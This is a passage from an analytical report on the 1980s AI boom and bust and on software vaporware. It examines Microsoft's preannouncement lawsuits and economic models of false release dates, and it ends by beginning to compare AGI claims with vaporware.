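Whether the project succeeded depends on which statement of its goals one uses. Doi, Furukawa and Fuchi (1989), in *Fifth-generation computer systems and their impact on society*, gave the aim as computers that could serve as "the foundation of an advanced information society in the 1990s". This statement is authoritative because Kazuhiro Fuchi directed the project, but it includes nothing measurable. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, understood the goals more narrowly, as tools for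 processing knowledge and highly parallel computers (machines with many processors working at once) to run them. The project also had a numerical target of 100 million logical inferences per second.

The engineers reached that number. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who assessed the project in June 1992, believed they had reached all the core milestones, though they had dropped some less central topics. Bibel (1992) called the project "an outstanding success" in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. He also wrote that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", but argued that economic impact was the wrong test for basic research. Bibel had followed the project sympathetically from its preparatory phase and admitted that readers might consider him biased.

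The next day, the *New York Times* reached the opposite verdict in a story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. It reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but much of it ran only on the project's own unusual hardware. According to *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, that hardware had kept other researchers from trying the software and sending back criticism.

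Bibel blamed part of the disappointment on the public, which had mistaken a vision in the first report for the final targets. But he also wrote that the vision was there "for political reasons", so the project's planners share the blame. They gained support with the broad vision and could later ask evaluators to judge them on the narrower targets. An outsider in 1982 could have guarded against this by listing the vision's promises and the targets separately and asking which list the budget depended on.

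Fear of Japan helped raise money in other countries. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 that presented the project as a threat to American computing, and Feigenbaum called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. He had co-founded two companies that sold expert systems. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, concludes that Feigenbaum tried to scare readers into action and that the danger he described proved unfounded.

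American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as a test case. Its planners repeated the first-step fallacy by assuming that existing AI methods would work on a large scale once computers improved. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, although work it had paid for at Carnegie Mellon was later useful for self-driving cars. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which restored AI funding that the government had cut after Lighthill's review.

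### The market for Lisp machines

Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that ran badly on the shared computers of the 1970s. Researchers at MIT designed a machine for it, and in 1980 members of the group founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Their computers had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools when few others did.

By 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58% of it. But Phillips found that excitement about AI had led companies to buy machines they did not know how to use. Such sales don't lead to repeat orders, and a revenue chart doesn't distinguish them from sales that do. By 1987, nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

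Meanwhile, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun were improving quickly. A Symbolics machine was still better for AI work, according to Phillips, but it cost about twice as much. The price of Symbolics machines fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp computers in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Bad management contributed to Symbolics' failure. In 1986, the company had signed ten-year leases on offices for growth that didn't happen.

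Many software companies sold "shells", inference engines without any rules, and left customers to add the knowledge themselves. That was the most expensive part of the work. Customers who had bought the software to save on experts needed new experts to maintain it, and few could afford a team like DEC's.

The rules themselves were still useful. Database companies added them to their products, and later firms sold finished programs for particular jobs. One of these firms was Trilogy, which former Stanford students founded in 1990 to sell other manufacturers what was in effect a general version of R1. By 1999 it had more than 800 employees.

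R1 saved DEC money, but there was still a bust among companies that tried to sell the same technique to everyone. DEC had a narrow problem that came up thousands of times, answers it could check, help from a leading university laboratory, and enough money to keep rewriting the rules. A buyer in 1985 who asked only whether R1 worked would have received a true but misleading answer. It would have been more useful to ask how many other companies had started such projects, and how many of those were still using the resulting systems two years later.

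### Researchers' warnings

Experienced researchers warned early that expectations were too high. In the 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled how researchers short of funding had once locked themselves into "ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that a fad would again create romantic expectations and then disappointment. In *Fortune* two years later, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, argued that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques and had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They thought real advances would need new ideas.

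The fullest warning came at the 1984 conference, in a panel discussion printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale, not the McDermott who designed R1, described a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He did not think this outcome, or even a milder version, was very likely.

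The other panellists disagreed about the danger. Schank expected large companies to set up AI groups with poorly trained staff, lose patience and complain to the government. He advised asking any company that set up such a group, "When do you expect what?" B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that systems with 30,000 rules would succeed where smaller ones had not. John McDermott, R1's designer, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support as long as some systems were useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among companies but expected government funding to continue and probably grow.

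Communications of the ACM says the bust happened "just as described" in Drew McDermott's scenario, which slightly overstates the match. DARPA did retreat, the Lisp machine companies did fail, and researchers did avoid the term "AI" in their proposals. But Japan continued its project for the full ten years, and most of the companies Phillips studied still existed in some form in 1999. The scenario was still more accurate than Ohlander's forecast or John McDermott's reassurance.

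Researchers who benefit from a boom have little reason to talk it down, so an outsider could have treated their warnings as better evidence than their enthusiasm. Schank's case is less clear. He had started a company, but he also wanted more people to choose science over building products, which gave him a motive to belittle expert systems.

### Was this boom about human-level AI?

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial products, not about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the medium term. If so, the bust does not show that people who predict HLMI tend to be wrong, because few people were predicting it.

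The shortage of forecasts is his best evidence. The collection he studied contains only three published predictions of HLMI or something similar from 1971 to 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one, all by extrapolating from the growth of computer power, which had little to do with expert systems. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the goal of human-like intelligence also disappeared from textbooks after the early predictions failed. Winston's 1977 textbook, for instance, gave the aims of AI as making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence. John McDermott told the 1984 panel that potential customers usually expected less of a system than he did.

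There is also evidence against Muehlhauser's reading. Schank told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies and believed that an expert system contained everything somebody knew and was "just like a person". When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer insisted that this was what expert systems were. Chandrasekaran recalled AI researchers talking five years earlier about cloning the human mind. Schank had once thought he could solve a set of very hard problems in ten years. Ten years later he had not solved them and thought even fifty might not be enough.

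The most ambitious project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat led at MCC. Lenat wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that entering the first part of that knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years. This is close to a forecast of general intelligence, although it gives an amount of labour and no date. Cyc grew to about 30 million rules but did not become what Lenat had hoped for.

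The small number of published forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the collection may be missing forecasts from outside its compilers' circles. And investors like Schank's developer could act on a belief in human-like machines without publishing a date for them.

Still, Muehlhauser is mostly right. The people who expected a machine "just like a person" were largely outside the field, and most of the money went into products for specific tasks. The Fifth Generation project and Cyc show that general intelligence was still an ambition, but they provide almost no dated predictions to score. The bust therefore belongs in a count of how often an AI technique that saves one company money does the same for most of the others that buy it, and should not be counted as a failed prediction in a base rate for AGI forecasts.

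## Vaporware and the Microsoft cases, 1982–2000

While large companies were buying expert systems, personal computer software makers were announcing programs they had not finished. Journalists and customers began to call such programs vaporware. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a firm that misses a date was lying or just wrong, but a lawsuit in the late 1990s made many of Microsoft's internal memos public. Readers can now compare the dates the company gave its customers with what its staff were writing to each other.

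### What the word meant

By the usual account, the word "vaporware" began at Microsoft. In 1982 Ann Winblad, who ran a small software company, asked two Microsoft engineers about Xenix, an operating system that some of her products depended on. One of them told her it was basically vaporware. Xenix was already on sale, so he meant that Microsoft had stopped developing it, not that it was late.

The word "vaporware" got its usual meaning from the first version of Windows. According to Time's *Computers*, Steve Ballmer, then a vice president of Microsoft, announced four release dates for Windows, beginning with April 1984, and the company missed all of them. In June 1985 he promised it "before the snow falls", and Microsoft released it that November, 19 months after the first date. Anyone who had dismissed this fifth promise because of the first four would have been wrong. Past slips are a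 good reason to doubt a new date, but Windows was also closer to completion with each new date.

Time explained that programmers can quickly turn an idea into a prototype good enough to show customers, but may then need months to refine and test it. Frederick Brooks managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s, and it arrived six months late. He concluded that software by its nature takes longer than people schedule, and that adding programmers to a late project often delays it further. Honest firms often miss their dates, so a missed date is weak evidence of dishonesty.

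Definitions of vaporware differ on whether the product has to be late, missing or announced dishonestly. *Memorandum Of The United States Of America*, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in court in January 1995, quotes four definitions from computer dictionaries, none of which requires the firm to have lied. One applies the word to announced software that "may never materialize". Another, from a 1991 dictionary from Microsoft's publishing arm, applies it to promised software that misses its release date, usually by a long time.

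### Copland, Cairo and Taligent

In the 1990s, three large projects to build a new operating system failed to produce what their owners had promised. Apple started Copland in 1994 to replace the ageing Macintosh system with one that would crash less and run several programs at once more smoothly. It hoped to release Copland in 1995 and later spoke of 1996. Apple previewed the system for the press and outside programmers. Its chief executive, Gil Amelio, promoted it at a developers' conference in May 1996, but Apple gave up on releasing it that August.

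Estimates commonly put Copland's budget at about $250 million a year. Apple used some of the work, including its new visual design, in Mac OS 8 in 1997. For the deeper changes, Apple bought NeXT, whose operating system became the basis of Mac OS X.

Microsoft announced Cairo in 1991. Its most ambitious feature was a new way of storing files that would let people find information by its subject instead of its location. Microsoft demonstrated Cairo to programmers in 1993 but never sold it. The company sometimes called Cairo a product and sometimes a collection of technologies, and nobody can say when a collection of technologies is late. Parts of the work reached customers in Windows 95 and later versions, but the new file storage did not, and Microsoft abandoned a second attempt at it in the 2000s.

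Apple and IBM set up Taligent in 1992 to finish an operating system Apple had begun in the late 1980s. The system was meant to run on several kinds of computer and let programmers build software from ready-made parts. By 1995, Taligent was instead selling a set of programming tools that ran on top of other operating systems. Few customers wanted them, and IBM absorbed the company. Some of its code for handling text in many languages survived in the programming language Java.

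All three look mainly like failed engineering. A firm that is only bluffing has little reason to pay large teams for years, and Apple badly needed Copland to succeed. Cairo is the least clear case, because announcing it also gave Microsoft's customers a reason to wait before buying a rival's system. Microsoft therefore had an incentive to keep talking about Cairo after its prospects had worsened, even if the project was sincere. The demonstrations could not settle the matter for outsiders, because they showed that some parts worked, while the difficulty lay in making all the parts work together.

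### United States v. Microsoft

The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Microsoft in 1990. According to Microsoft, one of the complaints was that it had announced a non-existent version of its operating system to keep computer manufacturers from choosing a competitor's. The commissioners split 2–2 over whether to act, and the Justice Department took over. In July 1994, the department filed a complaint and a proposed settlement on the same day, neither of which mentioned preannouncements. The settlement restricted Microsoft's licences and secrecy agreements. For example, Microsoft could no longer charge manufacturers for every computer they sold, including those with a rival's operating system.

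A federal judge had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, and in February 1995 Stanley Sporkin refused to approve it. Sporkin, in *Memorandum Opinion*, gave four reasons:

1. The government would not tell him what it had investigated, what it had found or what it had bargained away.
2. The settlement covered only MS-DOS, Windows and closely related products.
3. It would neither undo the advantage Microsoft had already gained nor stop other practices, including vaporware.
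4. Microsoft would not accept any new arrangement for checking that it complied.

Sporkin defined vaporware as announcing a product before it is ready for the sole purpose of stopping people from buying a competitor's. He worried about it because customers wanted an operating system with many programs, and programmers preferred to write for the system with the most customers. Buyers therefore hesitated to leave Microsoft even for something better. If Microsoft told them that an equally good product, compatible with their old programs, was about to appear, they had one more reason to stay.

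In 1994, Microsoft's lawyer told the judge that the vaporware accusation was entirely false. Gary Reback, who represented anonymous competitors of Microsoft, then gave the court pages from two Microsoft staff evaluations. Both concerned Borland, which sold programming tools under the name Turbo. One employee's list of achievements from the past six months included "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers" (QB3 was a Microsoft product). The other employee had planned to reduce "Borland's first mover advantage by preannouncing with an aggressive communications campaign".

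Microsoft accepted that the documents were genuine but denied that they described vaporware. Its lawyer wanted to reserve that word for cases in which no product existed when it was announced. Whether the firm met its date did not matter under his definition, and he said he would advise Microsoft to continue the practice. The first Windows would probably not count as vaporware by this standard, because Microsoft had a demonstration version, but it would easily count under the definition in Microsoft's own dictionary.

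The evaluations are good evidence of motive, but neither indicates that its author thought a date or a feature was false. They also concern programming tools, while Microsoft's monopoly was in operating systems. Sporkin concluded that the company's highest officials knew about the tactic, which is a lot to infer from two employees' accounts of their own work.

The Justice Department thought that a preannouncement breaks antitrust law only if the firm knows it is false and it helps the firm gain, keep or use market power, which is roughly the power to raise prices or shut out competitors. The department defended the knowledge requirement by pointing out that buyers benefit from honest information about future products. It also argued that intending to take sales from a rival cannot be enough, because firms that compete fairly intend the same thing. In a 1953 case, a court had found no violation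 even though a company announced a product and never released it.

The second condition was at least as hard to meet. Courts generally presumed that misleading statements to buyers had little effect on competition. The U.S. Department of Justice knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement affected competition enough to break the law. Even so, Time reported that IBM agreed to a $100 million settlement after a competitor sued it in 1968 over announcements of this kind. But in the 1970s IBM, Kodak and Xerox defeated most of the smaller firms that accused them of preannouncing and other aggressive tactics.

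Sporkin called the government's view narrow, but he misquoted it, writing "market share" where the department had written "market power". A small firm can gain market share with a false announcement and still have no market power. His better argument was that he was reviewing a remedy for conduct the government had already challenged, and earlier courts had sometimes banned lawful practices when that was necessary to reopen a market. So he wanted to know whether preannouncements were helping Microsoft keep its monopoly, even if they were legal.

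The government's test suits a court deciding whether to punish a firm, but it is a poor guide to whether a customer should believe an announcement. A company that sincerely believes its release dates but ships every product a year late passes the test each time, even though its customers would be foolish to rely on those dates.

Microsoft and the Justice Department appealed together. The department's lawyer argued that Sporkin had exceeded his authority by looking into practices that the government had chosen not to challenge. On 16 June 1995, the appeal court reversed his decision in an opinion by Silberman (1995), ruling that he had exceeded the permitted scope of review. Another judge approved the settlement that August.

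The reversal concerned Sporkin's powers, so it did not clear Microsoft of making false announcements. FindLaw's *Judge Sporkin*, a legal commentary on the first ruling, described vaporware as "not illegal" and "fairly commonplace". "Fairly commonplace" is accurate, but "not illegal" is too broad, since even the government's test would forbid a monopolist from protecting its position with an announcement it knew to be false.

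### Caldera v. Microsoft

Digital Research sold DR DOS, an operating system that could run programs written for Microsoft's MS-DOS. Novell bought Digital Research in 1991. In 1996 Caldera, a Utah software company, bought DR DOS from Novell, along with the right to sue over it, and took Microsoft to court. The main dispute over preannouncement concerned version 5.0 of each product.

| Date | Event |
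|---|---|
| Late April 1990 | Digital Research announces DR DOS 5.0, and Microsoft tells the trade press about MS-DOS 5.0 |
| May 1990 | Microsoft tells computer manufacturers to expect MS-DOS 5.0 by September |
| June 1990 | Microsoft sends out a first test version of MS-DOS 5.0 |
| June or July 1990 | DR DOS 5.0 goes on sale |
| September 1990 | Promised release of MS-DOS 5.0 |
| June 1991 | Microsoft releases MS-DOS 5.0, nine months late |

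There is strong evidence that Microsoft meant to hurt DR DOS. In early May 1990, Mark Chestnut, the product manager for MS-DOS 5.0, told executives that Microsoft had begun an "aggressive leak" campaign to build anticipation for his product and draw excitement away from DR DOS 5.0. He then met dozens of computer manufacturers in several countries. In a later self-evaluation, he wrote that Microsoft had told virtually all its manufacturers about MS-DOS 5.0, and that this had weakened Digital Research's chance of winning them over.

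By October, the trade magazine *PC Week* suspected what was happening. After an interview with the magazine, Chestnut told colleagues he had felt like Richard Nixon insisting he was not a crook. Another Microsoft executive, Brad Silverberg, wrote to *PC Week* that the leaks had not come from Microsoft and that the company had chosen the new features long before it heard of DR DOS 5.0.

In an April 1999 brief, Caldera compared Silverberg's letter with Microsoft's internal review of the project. According to the review, the team first learned of DR DOS 5.0 in spring 1990, and pressure from it was one of the main reasons for adding features. Caldera's lawyers chose the passages that helped them most, but they were quoting Microsoft's own files, and the letter is very hard to reconcile with Chestnut's memo or the internal review.

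Microsoft could have had a hostile motive and still believed the September date. In a statement about its request to dismiss the claim, Microsoft (1999) said that the date had matched its internal projections and that Caldera had not shown otherwise. It blamed the delay on decisions to improve the product and to test it more rigorously than any earlier version. It added that early announcements help other software developers and computer manufacturers plan their own products.

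Caldera argued fairly convincingly that the date was unrealistic. Its expert thought that three months, from the first test version to September, was too little time for testing. Caldera said that testing DR DOS 5.0 took five months, and that the same period would have delayed MS-DOS 5.0 until about November even if nothing had gone wrong. Microsoft's team was still adding important features in July. Phil Barrett, a senior developer who joined the project in May 1990, testified that he had known then that the schedule was unreasonable.

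It is harder to show that the people who announced the date knew this. Caldera relied on the minutes of a Microsoft meeting about Windows 3.0, which had shipped in May 1990. The minutes mention "fake" ship dates and lying to the team about schedules. But they concern a different product, and they may help Microsoft, because sales staff can honestly repeat a false date that their managers gave them. According to the review of MS-DOS 5.0, some programmers gave best-case estimates and were surprised to find them on the official schedule. A company that plans this way will miss its dates without anyone lying, so saying that a date is "consistent with internal projections" gives only weak assurance.

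An outsider in 1990 had none of these documents but could have asked whether Microsoft had settled the list of features. One of its developers later testified that any schedule for a new operating system is "largely meaningless" until the company has settled that list. Customers could also have noticed that Microsoft began talking about MS-DOS 5.0 in the same week that a rival announced a better product. The timing suggested a motive that made the announcement weak evidence of the release date, though it didn't prove the date false.

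### Later announcements and the 1999 rulings

Caldera accused Microsoft of repeating the tactic. In August 1993, as Novell prepared its own version 7, Microsoft announced MS-DOS 7.0 but never released MS-DOS 7.0 as a separate product. The product manager testified that any leak about a standalone MS-DOS 7.0 would have been vaporware, because Microsoft never had a formal schedule or launch plan for it. Caldera maintained that Microsoft shipped MS-DOS 7.0 inside Windows 95.

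The evidence that Microsoft doubted its own release date is stronger for Windows 95 than for MS-DOS 5.0. According to Caldera, leaks from August 1992 onwards predicted a release in late 1993. In April 1993 David Cole, a manager on the project, reminded Bill Gates that the original goal had been December and added, "I don't think anyone believed this date". The same month, he asked colleagues to keep quiet about a likely delay and worried that Intel might hear of it. A year later, an internal schedule gave 30 September 1994 as the date for sending the finished program to manufacturing, and somebody in the company asked whether it was "just propaganda mail". Windows 95 went on sale in August 1995.

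Cole's remark is not quite a confession, because he was writing after the schedule had failed, and managers often set ambitious dates to keep a team working hard. But the company needed to keep that internal target separate from what it told customers, and Caldera's evidence suggests that it did not.

Digital Research and Novell had delays too. According to Caldera, which was suing Microsoft, DR DOS 5.0 was at most a month late, version 6.0 was on time, and Novell's version 7 slipped from late summer to December 1993. If this account is roughly right, delays as long as Microsoft's were not inevitable in this business.

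Microsoft and Caldera also disagreed about the legal test. Microsoft wanted Caldera to prove that the announcements were knowingly false or misleading. Caldera argued that a monopolist should also be liable for an unreasonable prediction, even if it believed the prediction. Microsoft's test protects honest optimists, but it also lets a firm avoid liability by not looking closely at its own schedule. Caldera's test would prevent that, but it could make firms afraid to tell customers anything about their plans.

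The judge, Dee Benson, did not finally choose between the two tests. In *Caldera, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (Benson, 1999), he thought that unreasonableness was probably not the right test by itself, but he allowed it as evidence of knowledge because courts rarely have direct proof of what somebody believed. If a manager promised a product for the following week when nobody had even written its specifications, he reasoned, a jury could reasonably conclude that the manager was lying. In June 1999 he therefore refused Microsoft's request to dismiss the preannouncement claim without a trial.

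In his November ruling, Benson (1999) also let Caldera present its accusations together, without having to show that any one practice broke the law by itself. The alleged practices included licences that made manufacturers pay for MS-DOS even on computers sold with DR DOS, and error messages that made DR DOS seem incompatible with Windows.

In these rulings, Judge Benson decided only that a reasonable jury could side with Caldera, though people often read them as findings against Microsoft. At that stage he had to interpret the evidence in the way most favourable to Caldera, and much of the damaging history in the November ruling summarises Caldera's allegations.

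Consumer-protection law offered a simpler rule than either side's antitrust test. In 1985, the computer maker Commodore settled a Federal Trade Commission case over a claim about what its computer could do. It agreed not to say that a product would be available or have some capability unless the company had "a reasonable basis" for saying so. The toy and computer maker Coleco accepted similar terms in 1989. The rule does not require market power or proof of a lie. The commission has since used the same law against false claims about AI products.

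Caldera was seeking $1.6 billion in damages at a trial due to begin on 1 February 2000, according to Computerworld New Zealand. The parties settled in January and kept the terms confidential. Directions on Microsoft's *Caldera Lawsuit Settled* (2000) estimated the payment at about $275 million and noted that Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing. In 2009 Microsoft attached the agreement to a filing in another case, and the campaigning website Techrights (2009) reported the actual figure, $280 million.

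The payment was about a sixth of what Caldera had asked for, but it doesn't measure how likely Microsoft was to lose over its announcements. It also covered the claims about licences and incompatibility. Directions on Microsoft thought Microsoft also wanted to keep embarrassing evidence out of court and avoid encouraging other lawsuits. No jury decided whether anyone at Microsoft knew that MS-DOS 5.0 would not be ready by September 1990.

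## Why firms announce early, and how far AGI claims resemble vaporware

The Microsoft cases did not settle whether anyone had knowingly announced a false date. Economists have instead asked when a false date would be profitable. If it rarely is, most missed dates are mistakes, and customers should worry more about a firm's planning than about its honesty. The answers depend largely on how much a missed date harms the firm, which also matters for claims about AGI.

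### The argument that lying does not pay

Franklin Fisher and two colleagues wrote a 1983 book on the government's antitrust suit against IBM, which had announced its System/360 computers long before customers could buy them. They argued that deliberate lying was "highly improbable", because buyers eventually find out what a product is worth and a firm that breaks its promises soon loses credibility and sales (quoted in Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005, *Vaporware*). Fisher had been IBM's main economic witness in the suit, so he was not a neutral observer. The argument also assumes that buyers can switch to another firm. Microsoft missed four release dates for the first version of Windows, and Windows still came to dominate personal computing.

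Another reason a firm might not need to lie is that an honest announcement can decide which technology wins, as Farrell and Saloner suggest in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). They studied products that become more useful as more people own compatible ones. Suppose a firm truthfully announces a new system that will not work with the old one. Some buyers wait for it, so the old system gains fewer users and the new one starts with customers ready to buy. Without the announcement, those buyers might have joined the old system and made it too popular to displace. The announcement can also leave owners of the losing system stranded.

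Their model contains only true announcements, so it can't show that false ones are unprofitable. If anything, it shows what a firm could gain by lying, because buyers who believe a false date will wait just as they would for a true one.

In *Vaporware*, Levy (1996), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, imagined two firms selling equally good products that become more useful as they gain users. One firm will release an upgrade on one of three dates, and only that firm knows which. Just before buyers expect the upgrade, they will pay extra for the firm's existing product because they expect everyone else to join its network. If the upgrade will be late, the firm can collect this extra money sooner by promising an early release.

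Whether it does so depends on what buyers believed beforehand. The firm with the date 3 upgrade always tells the truth. The example percentages below fall on either side of Levy's two thresholds, which are a one-half chance of date 3 and a one-third chance of date 4.

| Chance buyers give to dates 3, 4 and 5 | Firm that will be ready at date 4 promises | Firm that will be ready at date 5 promises |
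|---|---|---|
| 55%, 35%, 10% | Date 3 (false) | Date 3 (false) |
| 55%, 15%, 30% | Date 4 (true) | Date 3 (false) |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | Date 4 (true) | Date 4 (false) |
| 40%, 25%, 35% | Date 4 (true) | Date 5 (true) |

When buyers are trusting, as in the top row, both late firms lie and admit the real date only after date 3 has passed. In the second row, the date 4 firm stays honest because buyers who saw it miss date 3 would probably assume it was the slowest kind of firm. When buyers doubt both early dates, no firm gains by lying. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm exploiting its reputation, so a good reputation makes the lie profitable.

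That seems to differ from Fisher's view because the two were describing different situations. The firm Levy describes releases one upgrade and has no later product for which it needs buyers' trust. Levy recognised that a firm with a series of upgrades might build a reputation by keeping its dates and exploit it later. He also left out honest mistakes, and for that reason advised against changing the law. In his 1996 draft, firms avoid vaporware only when buyers are sceptical. He seems to have become more optimistic about honesty afterwards, since Orrison (1997), replying to the published version in *Comment*, reports that it concluded firms will not produce vaporware.

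Choi and colleagues added the second product. In their model, a firm develops two products in turn, and each may turn out good or mediocre. Able firms are more likely to produce good ones. Before each release, customers decide whether to buy an existing product from somebody else or wait. A firm that knows its first product is mediocre can call it good, which persuades more customers to wait now but fewer to wait next time. It tells the truth if

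value of the customers it keeps next time ≥ profit from the extra customers it could mislead now

Able firms expect their next product to be good, so they value future customers more than less able firms do. If the second product matters enough, firms above some level of ability admit when their first product is mediocre, while firms below that level always claim to have a good one. Customers then think better of a firm that admitted a weakness than of one that hid it. The second product is the last, so a firm announcing it has no reputation to protect, and customers learn nothing from its announcement.

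Customers in this model do better on average with announcements than without them, even though some announcements are lies, because customers know which firms have reason to lie and discount what they hear. But Choi and colleagues concede that this result may not hold for products that become more valuable as more people use them, such as operating systems. The result is therefore least reassuring in the kind of market that produced the Microsoft cases.

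### A model in which the audience is a rival

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao published a different account in *Truth or Consequences* (2001). In their model, a false date is a way to keep a competitor out of the market:

1. A dominant firm knows roughly when it can finish a new product, and it names a release date.
2. A rival, which does not know how far the work has got, decides whether to develop a competing product.
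3. The dominant firm releases its product, on time or late.
4. If it is late, it pays a penalty, such as lost credibility or angry customers.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the size of the penalty matters. The dominant firm is equally likely to be able to meet an early date, six months behind it, or eighteen months behind it. Keeping the rival out is worth $12 million. The rival stays out only if it thinks the early date has at least a 40% chance of being true.

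| Penalty for each month late | Firms that name the early date | Chance that the date is true | Rival's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three kinds | 33% | Enters |
| $1 million | The punctual firm and the one six months behind | 50% | Stays out |
| $3 million | The punctual firm only | 100% | Stays out |

If firms pay no penalty for being late, any of them can announce the early date, so the rival learns nothing from it and enters anyway. Suppose instead that each month of lateness costs $1 million and that keeping the rival out is worth $12 million. A firm that is six months behind will bluff, because it pays only $6 million, but a firm that is eighteen months behind would pay $18 million, so it won't. Because the slowest firm doesn't claim the early date, the claim is credible enough to deter the rival, even though some firms making it are bluffing. At $3 million a month,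 even a six-month delay costs more than keeping the rival out is worth, so no late firm bluffs and every early date announced is true.

So deliberate vaporware requires a penalty for false announcements that is large enough to make announced dates believable but too small to deter every false one. If buyers and rivals had been ignoring every announcement, a modest increase in the penalty could even create vaporware.

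Choi and colleagues call the penalty "ad hoc" because Bayus, Jain and Rao assume it without deriving it from anyone's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the size of the penalty decides the outcome, and in practice that size depends on how well customers remember and whether they can leave. By 1995 courts had added little to the penalty, as the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in the Microsoft case.

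Bluffing can also be rational in other models, but they differ on which firms benefit from it. Haan's *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (2003) also finds that an established firm may falsely claim to have a new version in order to keep a competitor away. The possibility of bluffing can hurt consumers even when the firm's claim is true. Bao's *Vaporware* (2008) argues that dominant firms are unlikely to bluff, because when they persuade customers to wait, most of the sales they delay are their own. In Bao's model, vaporware is profitable only for a firm with a small market share and a product that is a large improvement.

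*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) models a market in which nobody is sure that customers will want a new product. An established firm's announcement may deter a rival from entering, but it may also encourage entry by suggesting that demand exists. If the firm is known to be poor at judging demand and gains little from telling customers early, it does best to announce plans it may not have. If it is good at judging demand, a rival can learn from its plans, so it may do better to develop the product secretly. It announces truthfully when its judgment is good and early publicity attracts many customers.

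### The record of 123 products

Bayus, Jain and Rao also compared promised and actual shipping dates for 123 products from 1985 to 1995. More than half shipped within three months of the promised date. The mean delay was 3.5 months, which suggests that a minority of long delays pulled the average up. The nine-month delay of MS-DOS 5.0 was therefore much longer than usual, and the 19-month delay of the first Windows was extreme.

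These figures provide a base rate of the kind Microsoft's customers lacked. A buyer who knew nothing else about a product could have added three or four months to the announced date and allowed for a much longer wait. Surprisingly, the researchers found no link between the length of the delay and how far ahead a firm had set its date, although longer projects usually have more time to go wrong. A date a year away was not noticeably less reliable than one two months away.

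They then tested the model's prediction that slips should be longest where the penalty is moderate. Their fitted curve was

V = −1.07 + 8.06C − 2.96C²

V is the slip in months and C is the cost of missing a date. The predicted slip is about 2.2 months when C is 0.5 (−1.07 + 4.03 − 0.74), about 4.0 months when C is 1, and about 3.2 months when C is 2. It peaks at about 4.4 months when C is 8.06/(2 × 2.96), or about 1.4.

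The curve has the shape the model predicts, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in slips. The rest comes from things it leaves out, which could include the difficulty of the programming, the quality of the managers and luck. Knowing C would therefore barely improve a guess about any one product's delay. No one can observe the cost of a missed date directly, so a measure of it may also pick up other differences between firms.

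Bayus, Jain and Rao took the pattern as a sign that some firms used vaporware on purpose, but honest firms could produce much of the same pattern. Products are late far more often than they are early, which also happens when programmers give best-case estimates and managers publish them, as Microsoft's review of MS-DOS 5.0 described. Orrison calls the result of honest error "fumbleware" to distinguish it from deliberate deception.

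The right-hand end of the curve, where slips get shorter as the penalty for a missed date grows, also has an innocent explanation. A firm that would suffer badly from a missed date has good reason to allow extra time in the schedule or put more people on testing, and either would shorten the slip even if no firm had stopped lying. The left-hand end is harder to explain this way. If the penalty worked only by making honest firms careful, slips would be longest where the penalty was smallest, but at that end they get longer as the penalty grows. This is the best evidence of intent in the data, though it is weak because the curve explains only a tenth of the variation.

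One long delay is weak evidence that a firm was bluffing. Suppose that 10% of firms bluff, that 90% of bluffers ship more than three months late, and that 45% of honest firms do too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.45, or 2, so a long delay raises the probability that a particular firm was bluffing from 10% to only about 18%. Internal documents like those Caldera obtained from Microsoft can change that probability much more.

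The sample may also understate the industry's delays. A product that never shipped, such as Apple's Copland or Microsoft's Cairo from these years, has no shipping date, so a study of slips can easily omit it. If the study had missed 12 such products, each already two years overdue when counted, including them would raise the mean slip from 3.5 months to about 5.3 and could bring the share that shipped within three months below half. The missing products matter even more for judging intent, since a firm that announced a product purely to scare off a rival might never have meant to finish it.

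### What AGI claims share with vaporware

The most obvious similarity is that a firm can profit from a claim long before anyone can check it. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) found that preannouncements of software and hardware raised the announcing firms' share returns over the long run. The gains were larger for firms with a record of reliability, which fits Levy's point that trust makes an announcement valuable. In the short run, though, share prices rose only if the firm gave specific information about the product, which a bare statement that AGI is close does not provide.

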